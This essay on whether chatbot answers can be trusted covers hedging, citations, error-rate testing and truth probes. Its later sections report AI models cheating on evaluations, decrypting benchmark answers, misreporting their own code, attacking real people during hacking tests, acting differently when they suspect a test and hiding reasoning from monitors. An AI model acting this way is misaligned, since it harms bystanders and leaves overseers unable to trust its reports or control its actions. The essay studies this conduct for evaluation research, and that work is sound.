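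The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than chance, at about 0.59 to 0.60. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Participants who were used to better answers may have expected more. That could explain some of the overestimation, but not why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

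Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident when explanations were longer. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while an answer with only a statement of confidence had about nine. The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation.

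A likely reason is that the models chose each answer before explaining it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model in this position produces whatever text best fits the answer, and so sounds sure of it. That would make the explanation poor evidence for the answer, much as a defence lawyer's closing speech is poor evidence of innocence.

When the researchers looked only at judgements in which a less confident model had used less confident words, the gaps in both calibration and discrimination narrowed. This analysis used a selection of existing judgements rather than a new trial, but it suggests that people can use a model's hedges when they match its confidence.

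Even so, matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Outside an experiment, someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask somebody else. This may be the main benefit of matched wording, but the study didn't measure it.

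### Does "unlikely" mean the same to both sides?

A hedge works best if the model and the reader give it roughly the same meaning. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the likelihood conveyed by each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models generally ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they tended to give higher numbers for the rest. The biggest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37, though people themselves disagree widely about that word.

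If a model tells a patient that side effects are unlikely, she may think the risk is lower than the model's estimate, even if that estimate is perfectly calibrated. A patient who reads that recovery is likely may make the opposite error and be less hopeful than the model's estimate warrants.

Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then separately asked what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27 points for the much smaller Mistral 7B, which would have had a smaller average error if it had answered 50 every time. But these tests show only how models define the words, and a model might use "unlikely" differently when it answers a medical question.

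Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions from earlier research, and used these numbers to interpret the hedges. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the hedges predicted better than chance which answers were right. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance.

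The researchers then used each model's record of right and wrong answers to work out what its hedges ought to mean. With these corrected meanings, the hedge in a single answer predicted its accuracy about as well as methods that ask the model the same question many times. Software can apply the corrected meanings easily, but few people will learn them for every chatbot they use. Training models to use hedges as people do would be more helpful.

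People also read hedges differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions in both languages, each with only the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

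Readers relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese, and they also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but readers who expect routine hedging seem to take less notice of it. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong. If people rely on 79% of such answers, they will rely on a false one about 12% of the time, compared with 7% in English. These estimates are rough because the error rates and reliance rates come from different sets of questions.

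People relied even more on plain statements such as "The answer is…" than on emphatic ones. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to say "definitely" to sound sure, and removing such words from its answers wouldn't solve the problem.

More detailed warnings can also backfire. In a large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing people the model's uncertainty about individual words or parts of words made them agree with it more. It apparently didn't help them find the model's mistakes. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer made people less likely to follow links or search the web. They may have treated the warnings as a substitute for checking.

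### When 60% becomes 90%

Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot which pier the island ferry leaves from. The chatbot assigns a 60% probability to the north pier, and its answers at that probability are right 60% of the time. But it answers, without hedging, "It leaves from the north pier," and the tourist ends up 90% sure.

He could check the timetable outside the harbour office, which would take five minutes. If he goes to the wrong pier, he will miss the ferry and wait 30 minutes for the next one. With a 40% chance of error, he would lose 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes on average by not checking, so he ought to check. But the flat answer has left him 90% confident, so he expects to lose only 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes and walks straight to the north pier. On average, he loses seven more minutes than if he had checked.

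The chatbot didn't know which pier was right, so its answer didn't meet the knowledge condition. But it could have usefully told him that the north pier was more likely to be the right one. It need not have been insincere, since on Mandelkern and Dorst's account being 60% sure can be enough for belief. It failed most clearly as a communicator, because it gave him no sign that this answer was much less certain than most.

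The tourist may have been reasonable to believe the chatbot. Suppose it gives 100 answers without hedging, 80 with 97.5% confidence and 20 with 60%. If it is well calibrated, 78 of the first group and 12 of the second will be right, or 90 in all. Someone who can't tell the groups apart should therefore be 90% sure of each answer. Only the chatbot could have told him which group this answer belonged to, and it failed to signal this, as Jones's rich trustworthiness requires.

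He would have checked the timetable if he had been told "Probably the north pier, but I'm not sure." Checking is worthwhile whenever his confidence is below 1 − 5/30, or about 83%, so he would check even if he took "probably" to mean 75% rather than exactly 60%. Small differences in how people and models use a word are harmless here, though they might matter to a patient deciding whether a risk is closer to 5% or 15%.

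But the hedge doesn't help him if he ignores it. The chatbot may say "I'm not sure" about everything, or it may follow the hedge with a long, confident history of the harbour that leaves him 88% sure. He then goes to the north pier as before and misses the ferry four times out of ten. The chatbot has at least been more honest with him. A good communicator who noticed that he was ignoring her hedges would try something else, such as telling him to check the timetable first.

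## Can users or testers verify that a model meets the conditions?

The tourist at the harbour could have checked the chatbot's answer against a timetable. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't have a timetable, and then they have only the text on the screen to help them decide whether to believe it. Professional testers have more evidence, since they can ask thousands of questions and sometimes look inside the model.

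### Magnus's five methods

Reading a chatbot's answer is much like reading a stranger's claim online. Magnus lists five methods people use to assess such claims and argues that chatbots undermine nearly all of them.

One method is to check whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has only a model of discourse and so can't care about the truth. That claim is probably too strong for current models, but their authority is still hard to establish. A medical journal has a reputation for medicine, whereas a chatbot answers questions about medicine, plumbing and Shakespeare, and a good record in one subject is weak evidence of reliability in the others.

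Readers also judge expertise by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because it is hard to learn how physicists talk without learning some physics. Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this fluency interactional expertise, and distinguish it from the contributory expertise of people who can do the work. The two usually occur together in people, but a language model can learn the style of almost any field, including fields in which it gets the facts wrong.

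Checking whether a claim is plausible works better, but only for rejecting claims. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who doesn't know the thesis can see that this can't be right, because two of the names don't match. But plausibility alone doesn't make an answer worth believing. A person's sincere assertion of something plausible about a minor matter may be reason enough to accept it, but Magnus thinks a chatbot gives no warning when it is only speculating. Current models do give some warning, which weakens this objection, but their hedges are still an imperfect guide.

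The fourth method is to test a source on what you already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, but he doesn't mean matching confidence to accuracy. It works with people because a speaker's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the hearer's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis in a new conversation, it replied that it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, a related and much-discussed topic, it often answered well and then invented an account of the thesis. A user who knew about inductive risk would have found the first answer good and believed the invented account.

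Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that someone who also consults traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. The first claim is a little too pessimistic. Asking again does catch errors when a model's answers vary, but not errors that a model repeats consistently or that several models learned from the same texts.

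Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model might well handle the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis correctly. But the difficulty with the fourth method arises with any model whose knowledge is patchy in ways its users can't predict.

### The novice and the expert

People have a similar problem with human experts. Someone who can't read a climate model may have to choose between two scientists who disagree about global warming. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that such a novice can use. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues ask in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* whether the same evidence would help someone judge a chatbot.

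| Goldman's evidence | With two climate scientists | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of their arguments | One answers objections, the other avoids them | It can argue fluently for either side |
| Agreement with other experts | Most climatologists agree with one of them | Other chatbots may share its training data |
| Other experts' opinion of them | Posts, prizes and citations | Experts can't fully explain its answers |
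| Interests and biases | An oil company pays one of them | Its training data and tuning are mostly secret |
| Track record | Earlier forecasts came true | It varies by subject, and companies revise the model |

What Heersmink and colleagues call opacity affects the last three rows most. Users don't know what texts a company trained its model on (data opacity), and they can't find out why it gave a particular answer (algorithmic opacity). When the paper was written in 2023, ChatGPT had passed legal and medical exams. But a model tends to be less reliable on subjects that its training data barely covers, and users who can't see the data don't know which subjects those are. They therefore can't tell whether the model's success on exams carries over to their own questions.

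Heersmink and colleagues accept that human minds are opaque too and that people still take directions from one another, but they think the usual remedies for opacity work less well for models. When a thermometer gives an odd reading, someone who understands thermometers can test it and vouch for it. Specialists can judge particular chatbot answers in their own fields, and engineers can describe when models tend to go wrong, but no expert can vouch in the same way for everything a chatbot produces. Jumbly Grindrod calls the lack of this guarantee an epistemic responsibility gap.

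A chatbot's opacity is also easy to forget because its sentences are so clear. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the paper's authors that Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. A reader who doesn't know that Leonardo died in 1519 would find nothing wrong with that sentence.

Heersmink and colleagues want companies to publish more about their data and models. Magnus doubts that this would help much, since a user who knew all the details still couldn't predict how likely an answer was to be true. He is probably right about details of the algorithm, but a list of the subjects that the data cover well and badly would be more useful, because users could use it to decide when to consult another source.

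### Do citations solve the problem?

Many chatbots now link to their sources, which they seldom did when Magnus and Heersmink et al. were collecting examples. With a link, the user can also check whether the page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is right.

In 2023, chatbots often cited sources that didn't exist. When Heersmink asked Google's chatbot Bard for an essay on the extended mind, a theory in the philosophy of mind, it cited a book by J. Sutton and P. Levy. John Sutton and Neil Levy have both written on the subject, but they have never published together, and the book doesn't exist. An expert would notice this, but a student might not. Chatbots that take their links from a search engine mostly avoid inventing sources, because the engine returns real pages.

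A cited source may not support the claim it is cited for. Wu, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from four chatbots to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

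The links these systems gave often failed to support their statements, so a link alone is weak evidence that a statement is true. An unsupported statement may still be true, however, and newer models may cite better.

Few users seem to follow the links. The Pew Research Center (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link in it in about 1% of visits. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and a person checking a film's running time may be satisfied to see the name of a well-known website next to the claim. People who ask about a medicine may check more often.

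Citations answer several of Magnus's objections for users who do click on them. These users can judge the authority of the page, if not of the chatbot, and can compare pages that different people wrote. Magnus also asks why anyone would consult a chatbot along with traditional sources, and one answer is that the chatbot may be the quickest way to find them. His objection about style remains, since a fluent summary of a page reads the same whether or not it is accurate. His objection to trusting a source on new matters because it did well on familiar ones also remains, since nine accurate citations don't show that the tenth is accurate. Users also see only the pages that the chatbot links, so even careful readers can miss another page that contradicts those pages.

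### What 300 correct answers show

A tester can check answers in bulk. Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks a model 300 questions about medicines, drawn at random from those that its staff ask, and a pharmacist finds every answer correct. The true error rate, p, may not be zero, because a model that occasionally errs can get lucky. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of 300 correct answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open, the tester sets this equal to 5%:

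(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model's error rate were 1% or more, it would answer 300 questions in a row correctly less than one time in twenty. A run of 300 correct answers therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. When a test finds no errors, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
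|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is wrong, a pharmacy needs about 30,000 correct answers in a row, and somebody has to check each one. Testing for rare but serious mistakes soon becomes very expensive.

The bound also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose 2% of the pharmacy's questions concern doses for children, so the sample contains about six of them. Six correct answers would not rule out an error rate as high as 39% on these questions. A model that got a third of children's doses wrong would still have about a 9% chance of getting all six right, and its overall error rate could be under 1%. The pharmacist's result is accurate for the pharmacy's questions as a whole, but a nurse on the children's ward would be badly mistaken to apply it to hers.

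Asking the same ten questions in 30 different ways would not help either. The 300 answers would not be independent, and the pharmacist would learn very little about how the model answers questions beyond those ten.

### Which questions, and which model?

The children's doses are an example of the reference class problem, which is a practical form of the generality problem about knowledge. A question about a child's antibiotic dose can be classed as a question about medicines, children, antibiotics or arithmetic, and the model may have a different error rate for each class. The narrowest class would be the most informative, but it contains too few examples to test.

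For a chatbot, the class has to include the preceding conversation as well as the question. Magnus's conversation about inductive risk changed the answer to the next question, so a test that opens a new conversation each time may be weak evidence of how the chatbot answers on the twentieth turn of a long one. The pharmacy can partly address this by testing the kind of conversation its staff actually have. This is much harder for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, whose users ask about all kinds of subjects.

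The model can also change. When Heersmink asked about the *Mona Lisa* again in July 2023, ChatGPT gave the date as 1502, which is about right. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" for this reason. He adds that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer. Results can also get worse, as when the rate of guessing on one benchmark rose again between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6. After an update, the pharmacist's 300 answers are evidence about an earlier version of the model her colleagues are using. She can run the test again or pay for a version that doesn't change, but a member of the public usually can't do either.

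Error rates are still meaningful, though Magnus sometimes suggests otherwise. An error rate for a named version of a model, measured on a described set of questions, is good evidence of how that version will do on similar questions. It is less than most people want, because they want to know whether the model is right about the question they are asking now.

Even a correct answer may not show that the model knew it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of capability. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task's setup. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to one benchmark online and decrypt the test data. It might have scored well without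 being able to answer the questions on its own. Testers can guard against this by writing new questions and reading the record of what the model did. These precautions help a lot in checking whether a model meets the knowledge condition.

### Testing commitment and communication

The commitment condition is harder to test because it has both a legal and a behavioural part. Contracts, terms of use and the courts determine whether anybody will answer for a false statement, so a lawyer can establish this without questioning the model. A tester can examine whether the model stands by its claims by challenging it with good and bad arguments and recording its responses. The result has the same limits as the pharmacist's. A model that resists 300 bad arguments may give way to the next one, and users who want a particular answer will keep trying new arguments.

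Sincerity is the hardest condition to verify. Tests like MASK can show that a model is insincere more easily than they can show that it is sincere. If a model's answers with and without pressure agree, it may have stated its belief both times or concealed it both times. To rule out concealment, a tester needs some way to learn what the model believes without relying on its answers.

Communicative competence can't be tested on the model alone, because it depends on what hearers come to believe. A tester could repeat Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with any group of users. Doing so is slow and fairly expensive, but it doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the model. Its main weakness is again the choice of sample, since a chatbot that communicates well with doctors may mislead their patients.

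### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers have tried to get at a model's beliefs directly with probes. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, which can have thousands of entries. To build a simple probe, researchers record these lists for many statements that they have labelled true or false. They then look for a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, such that the formula

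P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

gives high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones. The term w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. With only two numbers per statement, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, a statement with the numbers 1.5 and 0.5 gets a total of 2.5 and a probability of 92%. One with the numbers 0.2 and 1.4 gets a total of −1 and a probability of 27%. The researchers then try the probe on statements that it hasn't seen.

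Such probes work surprisingly well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deception by a Llama model. They set their probe so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary replies, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones in their tests. They still didn't think it was good enough to be a robust defence yet.

One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with these error rates will flag that reply and about ten honest ones, so only about 9% of the replies it flags will be deceptive. An investigator could still use the probe to decide which conversations to read, but a flag would be a poor reason to call any particular answer a lie.

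A probe can also succeed without revealing what the model believes. A blood test can measure a patient's iron level even if she has no opinion about it. Similarly, a pattern inside a model may carry information about truth that the model never uses. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's experiment partly addresses this problem, because altering the patterns they found changed the models' verdicts. But it could have changed the models' tendency to answer "true" rather than their beliefs about the facts.

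The probe may instead have found something that usually goes with truth. Educated people accept most of the true statements in a training set, and textbooks repeat them. A probe can't tell truth from these other properties if they always occur together in the examples. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) showed that probes trained on plain statements did badly on simple negations, so they weren't tracking truth. For example, a probe that could classify "Paris is in France" might fail on "Paris is not in France".

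Researchers can add negated statements to a probe's training set, and later probes do better. But researchers can label only statements whose truth they know. Users would most like to consult a probe when the model may know something they don't, or is saying something nobody can check. Researchers can't add labelled examples of those cases, so a tester has to assume that the pattern she found in easy cases means the same thing there.

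### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model whether it is being sincere does little to help a tester find out, because the answer is more testimony. A sincere model and an insincere one trying to be believed would both say yes.

Training makes verification harder because it casts suspicion on a model's reports about itself, whatever the model is trained to say. Petruzella (2025) calls this the credibility trap in *The Inconsistency Critique*. If a company trains its model to deny having inner experiences, the denials may be mere compliance, and the same suspicion applies if it trains the model to express uncertainty or to claim experiences.

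Petruzella focuses mainly on chatbots' reports of their own feelings and experiences, and objects that people treat these reports inconsistently. People accept what a chatbot says about the Battle of Hastings as testimony but dismiss what it says about itself as a pattern from its training data, even though it learned about Hastings from training data too. They also tend to accept a chatbot's denial that it has feelings and explain away its claims to have them, although training could have produced either.

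Anyone can look up the date of the battle, but a model's reports about itself can't be checked that way. Petruzella accepts this difference but thinks it doesn't justify refusing to consider a whole class of reports. Human reports of pain can't be looked up either. He suggests that a model's reports might be checked indirectly, by whether they stay consistent over time, fit its behaviour, or correspond to something researchers find inside it.

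These checks suggest how to use a model's self-reports as evidence about its testimony. Petruzella distinguishes reports about how a system is working from reports about preferences, feelings and conscious experience. "I have no access to a clock" is a report of the first kind, and an engineer can check it. So is "I'm 80% sure", which a tester can compare with the model's accuracy over many answers. A model that did well on both would have earned some trust in what it reports about its own workings. "I mean what I say" is harder to classify, but it has consequences for behaviour, so a tester can at least look for conduct that contradicts it.

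In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI was testing for its skill at hacking, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Testers therefore could not rely on its answers to predict what it would do, or on its written reasoning to tell whether its conclusions were justified.

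*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which Claude Fable 5.2 claimed that its programs used slightly different numbers from the ones in its own code. The author at first believed the model and suspected a fault in the automatic grader. Anyone who could read the code could discover that the claim was false, but the model's honest-sounding explanation nearly prevented this.

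### Models that suspect a test

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use, and they may behave better when tested, as people do when they think someone is watching. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that in audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked 10% to 15% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model raised the possibility of a test so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without many further experiments.

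By December, AISI had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Suppose a model being tested for sincerity never lies when it suspects a test, but otherwise lies in 30% of conversations where a lie would be useful. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 5% of ordinary conversations. When a lie would be useful, it will lie in 0.04 × 30% = 1.2% of tests and 0.95 × 30% = 28.5% of ordinary conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would not change the 1.2% rate, because the model would still suspect 96% of them.

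Real models don't seem to be that simple. A model may suspect that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and neither the suspicion nor the conclusion need change what it does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

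peralice's results, which the post describes as very tentative, point the other way at first sight. In one task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark that measured agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. But the line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding quite well. A model that guesses that its honesty is the point of the exercise has more reason to be honest than one that merely guesses it is in an exercise.

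Researchers can also look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge score how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to connect that awareness with a particular choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know whether to adjust the company's other results up or down.

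Testers could once rely on the reasoning a model writes out before answering to see whether it was planning to mislead them, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a good student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

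All this mainly affects evidence about commitment. A model that suspects it is being tested on geography can't gain knowledge by trying harder, so its correct answers are still evidence that it knows the subject. But a model could be honest in every test and choose to be dishonest later. Suspicion of a test also weakens good results more than bad ones as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation, since it may reason the same way when it isn't. In AISI's tests, two of Anthropic's models made no unprompted attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI said it couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being watched.

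### Letting outsiders in

The company that develops a model has better evidence than any outside tester because it has records of real use, earlier versions of the model and access to its internal activity. But it also has an interest in the results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs alone are becoming less useful as models learn to recognise them, which is a reason to give independent assessors some of the access that companies have.

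Two companies have begun to embed outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

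Preparing material for an outside assessor can help a developer find its own mistakes before the assessment begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got onto the internet during hacking tests and entered other people's systems, and it found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, and the company noticed this only while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

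Access of this kind could especially help with test awareness, because an assessor who can read records of ordinary use can compare them with the tests, as Hsu and Arnesen did from inside OpenAI. It won't show whether a probe has found a belief or only something correlated with one. The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent, since METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

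For most users, an assessor's report is itself more testimony, so it wouldn't satisfy a strict reductionist. But it does provide an expert who can vouch for the instrument, which Heersmink and colleagues found missing. People already rely on experts in this way when they use lifts and aeroplanes, which hardly any passengers have inspected.

### How well do we check people?

It would be unfair to require more of models than of human speakers without a reason, and people check one another very little. A man whose neighbour tells him the supermarket closes early doesn't test her on other closing times before believing her. People are also bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

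In some ways a model is much easier to examine than a person. A tester can ask it the same question a thousand times with no memory carried over between attempts, change one word to see how the answer changes, or record its internal activity while it answers. A court cannot do this with a witness. Like models, people notice when they are being tested. A learner drives carefully with an examiner in the car, and the state gives her a licence even though she may drive quite differently the next day.

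But the state can fine a driver the day after she passes her test, and it knows a lot about how people who pass go on to drive. Believing a neighbour is reasonable mostly because of similar general knowledge. People who speak fluently usually have some understanding of what they are saying, their honesty one day is a fair guide to their honesty the next, and a neighbour has to go on living next door. The man never established any of this about his neighbour in particular. Testers have to establish each of these things separately for a language model, and they may have to start again with a new version.

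There is also a reason to check a model more thoroughly than a neighbour. If the neighbour is wrong about the supermarket, one man misses his shopping, but a popular chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and they can't correct one another by comparing answers.

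## Is reliability enough if a model is not a trustworthy speaker?

A mother takes her feverish son's temperature with a thermometer, then asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a boy of his weight. She relies on a machine both times. The thermometer has no knowledge and can't take responsibility for an error, but people still rely on it because it is usually right. If the chatbot is usually right too, perhaps its failings as a speaker don't matter.

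On Craig's distinction, the mother would then be using the chatbot as a source of information and not as an informant, as Kant's neighbours used his regular habits to tell the time. Kant had told them nothing, so their belief was only as well supported as their own evidence that he was punctual. The mother would likewise need her own grounds for thinking that the chatbot's figures match the correct doses, and she couldn't also appeal to an assurance from the chatbot.

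### When is a belief from an instrument justified?

Philosophers use the term "instrument-based belief" for a belief that comes from reading an instrument such as a clock or a thermometer. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) starts from Ernest Sosa's account of when such a belief is justified. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary reason to assume that it is, such as having seen it work or heard from others that it does.

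The second requirement is much like what a reductionist asks of anyone who believes a speaker. So the mother still needs evidence, even if she treats the chatbot as an instrument.

Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even an atomic clock departs slightly from the ideal second, so on Sosa's account nobody would ever be justified in believing a clock. Iizuka replies that people who see 1:55:06 on a clock believe only that it is about 1:55. They always interpret an instrument's output, and they need it to be stable, meaning that the relation between the output and the world stays constant. A man who sets his clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late can still learn the time from it, but he couldn't from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

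### Taking an answer at face value

People can interpret speakers in the same way. Iizuka imagines a visitor who sees all colours reversed and sincerely reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him hears this and correctly concludes that the sky is blue. In a more familiar story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares, concluded that prices were about to fall, and sold his own.

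Iizuka therefore proposes to classify beliefs by how the hearer treats the source, whatever the source is. A hearer who believes what the source says treats it as a testifier, while one who uses its output to work out something else treats it as an instrument. For example, when ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" as if it meant losing a fight or a lawsuit. A translator who knows this can correct the term and produce a good translation, even though ChatGPT is an unreliable translator.

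It would be rude to treat a person like this, but few people would worry about that with a chatbot. Its users can also test it repeatedly and tell one another about its quirks. But this only helps with errors that follow a pattern, and an update may change the pattern. If the chatbot always doubled the dose, the mother could halve it. In practice she can only accept or reject the figure, so she has to treat the chatbot as a testifier even if she thinks of it as a gadget.

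For such cases Iizuka offers a simple model. Let *a* be the share of the source's answers that are true, and *b* the chance that the hearer judges an answer correctly, accepting it if it is true and rejecting it if it is false. The share of the accepted answers that are true is then

P(true | accepted) = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

A good enough listener can learn a lot from a poor source. Suppose a source is right only 60% of the time and the listener judges 90% of its answers correctly. Out of 100 answers, he accepts 54 true ones and four false ones, so about 93% of what he comes to believe is true.

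Iizuka accepts that people may not judge chatbots this well, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did not. Their AUROC of about 0.59 corresponds to a *b* of 0.59 for a listener who accepts or rejects each answer and is equally good at spotting right and wrong ones. With that *b*, the 93% falls to 68%.

### Freiman's third category

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that beliefs based on what a chatbot says fit neither of the usual categories, instrument-based belief and testimony-based belief. Theories of instrument-based belief deal with signs and indicators, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. Theories of testimony deal with sentences, but they usually assume a human speaker who intends to tell someone something, can be held responsible and can be trusted. Freiman therefore suggests a third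 category, technology-based belief, for beliefs people form from the sentences of something that isn't human.

His 2024 paper adds the notion of AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if a conversational AI produces an output that states or implies a claim, no other human is directly involved in producing or delivering the output, hearing it feels much like hearing it from a person, and the claim is true. A chatbot that assembles an answer about vaccination numbers from official data qualifies, but the recorded voice of a defibrillator doesn't, because people composed its instructions in advance.

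The definition is too broad. If a chatbot picked the boy's dose at random and happened to be right, all of these conditions could hold, but his mother wouldn't know the dose. Freiman could add a requirement of reliability, but then reliability, more than the other conditions, would determine whether she knows. Iizuka similarly complains that nobody has yet worked out when a technology-based belief is justified.

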